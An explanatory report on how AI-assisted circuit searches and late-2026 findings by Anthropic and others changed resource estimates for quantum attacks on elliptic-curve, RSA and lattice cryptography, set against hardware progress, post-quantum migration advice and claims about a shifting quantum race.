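Estimates of the resources needed for other quantum attacks also fell in the same months. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search driven by a language model to redesign an attack on RSA, the other main kind of public-key cryptography now in use. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, in this case one with 2,048 bits. Claude's elliptic-curve circuit performs point addition, which the RSA attack doesn't use, so the circuit doesn't directly affect that attack.

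Li's team started from a 2025 design by Gidney, which avoids most arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers by working with remainders modulo roughly 20,000 small primes and then combining them. Gidney's circuit looks up a separate table entry for each prime, while the new one saves most of the lookup work by sharing each lookup among up to 24 primes. The new circuit also changes how numbers pass from one stage to the next.

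The result needs 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, counting gates by Gidney's convention. By a stricter count, the same circuit needs just over a billion gates, and a version with 2,485 qubits needs fewer than a billion. The lowest gate count is 78.6% below that of Gidney's designs, and the lowest product of gates and qubits is 70.1% lower. The smallest machine that could run the attack hardly changed, from 1,323 logical qubits to 1,306. The search made the attack much shorter on larger machines but did little to bring forward the date when a machine could first run it.

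This paper also builds on the preprint more directly than the other work that cites it. Li and colleagues cite Gu's results as evidence that automated search can improve separate components, and they adopt the preprint's file format for circuits. They had to go beyond its method of checking because some of their registers overflow about once in ten billion cases, which random tests would almost never catch. They instead calculated limits on those failures mathematically. Another November paper, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), which deals with Bitcoin's curve, also cites the preprint, so specialists in quantum attacks were treating it as part of their literature within six weeks.

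The savings in the other estimate come mainly from different hardware. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, calculate that 22,593 physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in 3.14 days. Breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve would take about 29,600 qubits and an hour. The team treats the Bitcoin figures as rough upper limits because it reused parts designed for RSA.

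A cat qubit stores information in two opposite states of an electromagnetic oscillation. Adding energy to the oscillation makes accidental flips between 0 and 1 exponentially rarer, while sign errors become only gradually more common. Error correction can then concentrate on the sign errors, which takes many fewer qubits. The elliptic-curve attack uses about 20 physical qubits for each logical one, compared with several hundred in Google's estimate. The circuit is about the same size as the low-gate version by Schrottenloher, who also co-wrote the paper.

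The main RSA estimate assumes a qubit would go about 100 years without an accidental flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If flips came about once an hour, the team estimates that the attack would need around 45,000 qubits, still a small number for this field. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, so they have an interest in presenting cat qubits favorably.

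These estimates continue a longer decline. In 2019, the leading estimate for RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 it was under a million. Better circuits reduced it by roughly a factor of four, and better use of the hardware accounted for the rest. The estimates rest on different assumptions, so one can't multiply the newest savings together. For example, Li's low-gate circuit uses 2,433 logical qubits, while the cat-qubit estimate for RSA depends on a design with 1,433.

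### Present safety and the time left

One reading of the October result is that a subroutine needing fewer resources does not make any key less safe today. This is true as long as no machine can run the attack. Breaking a Bitcoin key required a machine with 1,200 logical qubits in September and 935 in October, but the key was equally safe in both months.

The other reading is about how much time organisations have to prepare. A large organisation needs years to replace its cryptography, and in some cases attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. If a hospital's records have to stay secret for ten years and the hospital needs five years to change its systems, it should start at least fifteen years before a suitable machine exists. Each fall in the estimates may bring that machine nearer and leave less time for the change.

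Signatures are different because a forgery only works while people still trust the key, so a web server that replaces its signature keys before the machine arrives loses nothing. The problem is harder for blockchains, because some public keys stay visible permanently and users have to agree on any change. Post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers) also takes more storage and bandwidth than elliptic curves, and Bitcoin users have split before over proposals that raised the demands on the network.

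Both readings are right, but the second makes a stronger case for hurrying because of the trend than because of the October circuits in particular. Babbush and colleagues were already urging cryptocurrency communities to migrate without delay in the spring, based on an attack with fewer gates. Someone who had planned around their estimate would have little reason to change the plan because of Claude's, while a plan based on the 2019 figure of 20 million qubits already needed revisiting well before October.

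The circuits matter somewhat more as evidence about the future. Claude found its design in 53 hours, and Li's team then used a similar search and reported large reductions in the resources needed to break RSA. If such searches keep finding improvements, resource estimates may fall faster than planners assumed when human specialists did all the work. But the estimates can't fall indefinitely, and after this year's competition point addition may have less room for improvement than it had in March.

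### The lattice papers of 30 November

The replacement systems standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Six weeks after the circuits, Anthropic reported that an internal research version of Claude had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

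Martin reports that rumours had circulated for two weeks beforehand, including false claims on social media that RSA had been broken. One of the four papers describes the attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the clearest account of what the attack means. CIRG is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had been shown the results by Anthropic on 16 November. The panel calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Breaking the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, compared with around 2²⁷ Toffoli gates for the attack on Bitcoin's curve.

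The attack still matters in theory because, for lattices with a fixed number of components of size n, the number of steps grows more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. It grows as n raised to a multiple of log n. This formula alone doesn't give the number of steps needed to break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because it doesn't fix the multiple and leaves out other factors. With n at 256, the size both standards use, and a multiple of 1, it gives only 2⁶⁴ steps, which sounds within reach, but CIRG's estimate of the resources needed shows how misleading that figure is. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the slower growth doesn't carry over to them directly.

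CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break in practice. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would leave organisations on systems that take far fewer quantum resources to break. It also recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another.

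Ryan advised those already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack. Many people use ML-KEM without knowing it, because Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage support it. Two days later, NIST (2026) said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

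The October circuits reduce the resources needed for an attack that researchers have known since 1994, on systems already due for replacement. The lattice attack is a new idea against the replacements, but nobody could carry it out even with a very large quantum computer. Someone who confused the two might conclude that Claude had undermined both the old cryptography and the new, and that there was no point in switching.

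### The unpublished weaknesses

A third discovery led to the official warnings in December. On the 2nd, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It gave no details, and many people could reasonably have assumed it meant the lattice papers, which were two days old.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had called the discovery of the threat new and valid. Whitehouse said it concerned different algorithms, which are in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

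Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The statement doesn't mention the October circuits, and its description doesn't fit them. Claude's circuits carry out a known attack with fewer resources and expose no flaw in the mathematics of elliptic curves. The researchers had also published them openly seven weeks earlier.

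Confusion between the two became more likely on 8 December, when Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relayed a New York Times report that the unpublished weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography and that Anthropic had known of it since at least October. The company, month and kind of cryptography are the same as in Antipov's headline. Tangermann presents the weakness as a more immediate danger than anything that depends on future quantum computers. If it makes attacks with ordinary computers practical, it will matter far more to people who use elliptic curves than the number of Toffoli gates in a quantum attack. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how close it comes to that.

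US and British agencies advised a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up ahead of a 1 January deadline and to make their cryptography easier to replace. NIST asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with their most critical systems, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent action. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US guidance in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems in the first half of 2027, having previously expected the move to take several years.

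## Practical value and the argument that AI is running ahead of the hardware

Eurasia Review published an article arguing that AI is reshaping the quantum race before the hardware is ready. A full case for that thesis needs four steps:

1. Better software lowers the size of machine that a useful job needs.
2. AI now produces such software quickly.
3. Quantum hardware still falls short of what those jobs need.
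4. The contest between companies and between states is therefore already changing.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. If every competitor can download the same improved circuits, they all get closer to the goal, but none gains an advantage over the others.

### Nine years of savings on one molecule

The best-known record of how much software can reduce the resources a quantum calculation needs concerns FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms inside the enzyme nitrogenase. Bacteria use the enzyme to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, while fertiliser factories need high temperatures and pressures. Chemists would understand the reaction better if they could accurately calculate the energies of the cluster's electrons. The electrons interact so strongly that this is difficult with many standard methods, and FeMoco became a common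 test case for resource estimates.

In 2017, researchers estimated that the calculation would need about 50 trillion Toffoli gates. The estimate is now about 340 million, roughly 150,000 times lower. At the 15 microseconds per gate that Google assumed in its Bitcoin estimate, a single run would take 24 years with the 2017 design and 85 minutes with the new one.

Most of the saving came from changes of method. The 2017 estimate by Reiher and colleagues relied on a product formula, the kind of method that NVIDIA's team set out to improve. Later designs built the molecule's energies into the circuit more directly and compressed the large table of numbers describing how the electrons repel one another, so that it took fewer gates to load. Gu and colleagues similarly attribute recent savings elsewhere in the field to coordinated changes in the arithmetic, data representation and reversible circuits.

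This history is strong evidence that software can bring a job within reach, but the design with fewer gates needed more qubits. The 2017 design needed only 111 logical qubits. In 2021, Lee and colleagues reduced the gate count to 5.3 billion with a design that needed 2,142 logical qubits. That was a good exchange, since the older design would have taken decades to produce one answer, but a company with 111 logical qubits could in principle have run the older design and not the newer one.

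Cutting gates saves physical qubits indirectly, because a shorter program can tolerate a higher error rate and each logical qubit therefore needs less protection. The saving is modest because each increase in protection divides the error rate by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is ten, a program with 10,000 times fewer gates needs only four fewer of those increases. Lee's team still estimated that the calculation would take four million physical qubits.

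The figures above are for a simplified model of FeMoco. Lee's team estimated that a larger model, which includes more of the relevant electrons, would need 32 billion gates.

How far Claude's October designs for decoders or numerical functions would shrink a real machine depends on the rest of the program, which the preprint's counts leave out. A program's gate count is the sum of the gates in its parts, but its peak number of qubits depends on whichever part needs the most at one time. Suppose a program holds 1,000 qubits of data throughout, and one subroutine needs another 2,000 while a later one needs another 1,500. The peak is 3,000. If someone redesigns the larger subroutine to use 200 extra qubits, a tenfold improvement, the peak falls only to 2,500, because the other subroutine now needs the most qubits.

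### How quickly AI is adding to the savings

Claude's point-addition search took 53 hours, and by the end of November teams at Google, Phasecraft, DeepMind and NVIDIA had reported their own AI-assisted savings. Results from several groups within weeks of each other are better evidence of rapid progress than any single run.

FeMoco gives some idea of the pace before that. Between 2017 and 2021, when language models could not yet design circuits, the gate count fell by an average factor of almost ten a year. Since 2021 it has fallen by an average factor of less than two a year. Human researchers therefore made enormous savings on their own, and the easiest ones may be gone. AI searches could restore the earlier pace, but the results so far don't establish that they will. Some of the largest reductions reported this autumn came from tasks where the old designs had received little attention,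 and savings of that kind can run out quickly.

AI is also contributing to the theory of what such searches can find. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that an ordinary algorithm can match a quantum one on most inputs without reading the input exponentially more times. Exponential savings in reads need some structure in the problem, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits, and a better circuit cannot add that structure, although it lowers the resources an algorithm needs.

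The contrast between fast AI and slow hardware is also too simple, because AI is speeding up some of the hardware work. For example, according to QuEra (2026), Claude's software restarts a quantum computer's laser system in seconds, where an expert needs minutes, and holds the lasers steadier than a specialist tuning them by hand. The company plans to try the approach on other subsystems. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* adds Anthropic's caveat that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning is imperfect and that experts still have to supervise it around real equipment.

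### What current machines can run

According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), IBM and Google had superconducting machines at the end of 2025 with more than 100 qubits and an error in roughly one of every 1,000 two-qubit gates. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine made fewer errors and could connect its qubits more freely, but ran orders of magnitude more slowly. Neutral-atom machines had many qubits but were less accurate.

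Preskill (2025), a physicist at Caltech, listed some of the largest simulations that researchers had run on quantum computers. Phasecraft used 72 qubits and 4,372 two-qubit gates on Google's Willow chip to simulate electrons moving on a six-by-six grid. Quantinuum ran a related simulation on its Helios machine with 90 qubits and 3,439 gates.

Křelina reports a more recent experiment in which Rutgers University, IBM and others controlled up to 100 qubits on a 156-qubit processor by measuring some of them during the run and acting on the results. The experiment used nearly 5,000 two-qubit gates and nearly 5,000 measurements and resets. The measurement trick for clearing scratch qubits also depends on being able to measure qubits during a run and act on the results.

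The table sets these runs beside what some of the proposed programs need.

| Run or program | Qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electron simulation on Helios | 90 physical | 3,439 two-qubit gates |
| Electron simulation on Willow | 72 physical | 4,372 two-qubit gates |
| Rutgers and IBM feedback experiment | up to 100 physical | nearly 5,000 two-qubit gates |
| Claude's point-addition circuit | 935 logical | 4.0 million Toffoli gates |
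| FeMoco, 2021 design | 2,142 logical | 5.3 billion Toffoli gates |
| DeepMind's fusion simulation | 4,338 logical | about 106 billion T gates |

The gap is wider than it looks from the numbers, because each logical qubit takes many physical ones and each Toffoli gate takes several simpler operations. DeepMind's team said its simulations would probably be too large for the first generation of error-corrected machines, even after the reductions its agents found. Those machines should manage about a million operations, and the fusion circuit needs around 100,000 times that many.

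The most encouraging hardware result of the same month came from Quantinuum. Křelina reports that the company reached a logical fidelity of 99.9995% on Helios, or five uncorrected errors per million operations. This was ten times better than its result a month earlier and, according to the company, more than 100 times better than the best published figure for a superconducting processor.

In *The Google Willow thing*, Aaronson says Google would claim a "true" fault-tolerant qubit only when two-qubit gates between protected qubits fail about once in a million times. Quantinuum's figure is within a factor of five of that rate, if the operations are comparable.

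Claude's point-addition circuit needs much more. At five errors per million operations, its four million Toffoli gates would produce about 20 errors even if each gate counted as a single operation. This count is generous because qubits can also develop errors while they wait. If all 935 qubits were exposed to the same error rate at every step, a single addition would have about 3.75 billion chances for an error (the qubit count times the Toffoli count) and produce nearly 19,000 errors.

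Quantinuum found that each time it strengthened its error-correcting code, the remaining errors fell about twelvefold. If the pattern continues, strengthening the code two more times would be enough on the generous count, and about five more times on the strict one. Engineers therefore seem to know how to tackle the error rate. The number of qubits is a bigger obstacle, because stronger codes use more physical qubits for each logical one and Helios has only 98 in total. The company expects to introduce a larger machine, Apollo, by 2029 and says Helios's performance already matches Apollo's targets. QuEra plans to offer its fault-tolerant machine, Libra, through Amazon's cloud service in 2028.

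Some commentators doubt that such machines will ever be useful. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, an essay prompted by the later lattice results, wrote that quantum computers "don't exist" and that the ones companies offer do nothing useful. He pointed out that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with one. Recht is right that nobody has delivered the fast factoring that Shor's 1994 algorithm made possible in theory, and a smaller circuit would have no practical value if no machine could ever run it. But factoring records are a poor measure of progress, since even small numbers need long, reliable circuits. The record would barely rise until error correction worked well, and might then rise quickly. Google and Quantinuum have both reported error rates that fall as the error-correcting code gets larger, which is better evidence about whether the machines can work.

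### Quantum advantage and commercial advantage

A quantum computer shows quantum advantage when it does something that no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. The task doesn't have to be useful. Much of the early work had the machine sample from the output of a random circuit, which is very hard for ordinary computers on reasonable assumptions but solves no practical problem. An older article in APS Physics reported that on problems of real interest, such as the energies of a cluster of atoms, quantum simulations were no more accurate than ordinary ones at the time.

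Such claims can be temporary, because someone may find a better ordinary method. In August, the newsletter Quantum Pirates described how IBM's Quantum Advantage Tracker publishes circuits and results so that other researchers can try to match them without a quantum computer. The software company Algorithmiq said its simulation of an uneven material had gone unmatched for eight months, and released its own best ordinary method to help challengers.

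Commercial advantage is harder to reach. It means that a quantum computer does paid work better or more cheaply than ordinary computers can. Opinions Libres (2025), a blog on quantum technology, argues that value depends on the return on investment compared with competing solutions, and that the field rarely discusses prices. Its price estimate for a machine that can run a trillion reliable operations on about a thousand logical qubits ranges from $10 million to several billion dollars.

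Claude's circuits demonstrate neither kind of advantage, because the preprint compares quantum circuits only with other quantum circuits. A decoder that needs 9,100 times fewer resources than its predecessor could still be far slower than an ordinary chip. Taken alone, all eight tasks are jobs that ordinary computers already do well, which is how the evaluator could check them. At 15 microseconds per gate, a quantum computer would need about a minute to add two points on the curve, while a laptop does it in well under a millisecond. The quantum version is useful only inside a larger algorithm that runs it on a superposition and then extracts something an ordinary computer could not find.

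In the early coverage, 林 and Antipov came closest to saying this with their caveats about hardware, but neither discussed quantum or commercial advantage by name. The preprint's abstract mentions "useful quantum advantage" only as something that requires efficient algorithms as well as large processors.

The savings could still matter a lot to a future customer, because fewer gates mean less time on an expensive machine. Suppose a machine costs $1 billion and runs continuously for five years. Each hour then costs about $23,000 before staff and electricity, and an 85-minute FeMoco run costs about $32,000. On a $10 million machine, the same run costs about $320. With the 2017 design, neither machine would finish the run in its lifetime. Software made the run conceivable, but whether a chemical company would pay for it depends on the price of the hardware and how well the company's existing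 methods work.

AI may improve those existing methods as well. Preskill asks in one of his slides whether AI will "eat quantum's lunch", since a model trained on good data might predict a molecule's behaviour without a quantum computer. He adds in his notes that some of the training data will have to come from quantum computers, simulators and experiments. AI could therefore delay commercial advantage in some fields while better circuits bring it closer in others.

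### Would useful machines arrive sooner?

Anthropic says that Claude's designs could bring forward the date when a quantum computer can attack Bitcoin, and a rough calculation shows by how much. The smaller of Google's circuits for this attack needs 1,200 logical qubits, and Claude's needs 935. If the number of logical qubits in the largest machine doubles every year, that reduction brings the date forward by a little over four months. If the number grows tenfold each year, the gain is about six weeks, because faster-improving hardware would make up the same difference sooner.

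The Hermitian decoder's 80-fold saving in qubits looks like a much larger effect, equal to more than six years of annual doubling, but it probably wouldn't bring a useful application forward by that long. It would do so only if the old decoder had been holding the application back and nobody would have improved it in the meantime. Companies don't usually plan around a subroutine that needs 190,000 logical qubits, and a specialist would probably have looked for a smaller one before anybody built a machine that size.

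Using fewer gates can also bring a date forward, by allowing a machine with a higher error rate to complete the computation. This effect is harder to express in months because it depends on which problem the engineers solve last. A company with accurate qubits but too few of them gains nothing from a shorter program that needs just as many qubits.

Anthropic's statement is reasonable as a claim about direction. Křelina is more careful: he says automated searches for new constructions may supply part of future progress, and he doesn't predict when. The FeMoco record supports his view that new constructions are important, and this autumn's results support his view of automated search.

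### Which race is changing?

Writers use "the quantum race" for several contests, and AI affects them differently.

The researchers released the October circuits with the code, so a superconducting company, an ion-trap company and a Chinese state laboratory can all use them in the race to build the first useful quantum computer. The circuits may help some companies slightly more than others, depending on whether their machines are short of qubits or of speed.

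*Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026), an article on the security site War on the Rocks, is about the first quantum computer able to break codes. It opens with a hard drive filling up with encrypted secrets, whose owner is waiting for a machine that can read them. A government storing such data would gain most from a circuit its rivals lacked. Claude's circuit is public and, as the earlier comparison of full attacks showed, needs more gates than Google's designs from March, so it gives no state a lead. A government or company could gain one by using AI to find a much better attack and keeping it secret, and outsiders would find that lead hard to detect.

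A third use of the word concerns selling and running machines. In *The quantum computing race is becoming a deployment race*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Anderson (2026) sees attention moving from theoretical potential to practical application. AI has already contributed here, on working equipment. As eWeek points out, quantum computers are hard to install outside specialist laboratories if one of a few experts has to deal with every unusual failure. QuEra's laser controls address that problem directly. Although no one claimed a thousands-fold improvement for them, they will help QuEra's customers sooner than a circuit for a machine with 935 logical qubits will.

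The Eurasia Review thesis is most convincing as a claim about who controls the design tools. The October files are public, but a group that wants to run its own search still needs a capable model and the money to use it. Quantum companies that once needed mainly physicists and hardware may now depend on AI companies too, as Phasecraft did when it ran its agents on Claude models. Google has an unusually strong position because it builds both Gemini and the Willow processor, and can adapt circuits to its own hardware. The advantage is not exclusive, since Phasecraft could use a model it had not built, and participants in the ECDSA.Fail competition produced excellent circuits with AI tools they chose. It would grow if AI companies kept their best models to themselves.

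Governments are spending heavily on quantum computing and AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026) reports that on 2 December the European Commission announced plans to set aside up to €50 billion for the two together, to avoid losing ground to the United States and China. It also reports that, after several failed predictions, people now expect practical uses within years rather than decades. The total doesn't show how much would go to quantum computing, and the announcement is not evidence that AI-designed circuits influenced the plan.

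SIPRI's *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence and quantum computing* (2026), a backgrounder from the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that states mostly treat AI and quantum computing as parallel but separate priorities, with separate communities of experts. One would expect their policies to treat the two together if AI had already reshaped competition between states. Policies that mention both usually list them among technologies to protect. Policymakers broadly agree on two quantum risks, broken encryption and the loss of technological leadership through dependence on rivals or leaks to them. Michal Krelina, who co-wrote the backgrounder, appears to have written the Lupa.cz digest as well.

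The EU's 2025 quantum strategy says that AI and quantum computing will speed up each other's development. The draft Quantum Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, makes AI-based calibration, control and error correction research priorities. It also notes that advances in frontier AI could put post-quantum cryptography at risk. According to SIPRI, the draft does not address the other risks of using AI to develop quantum computers.
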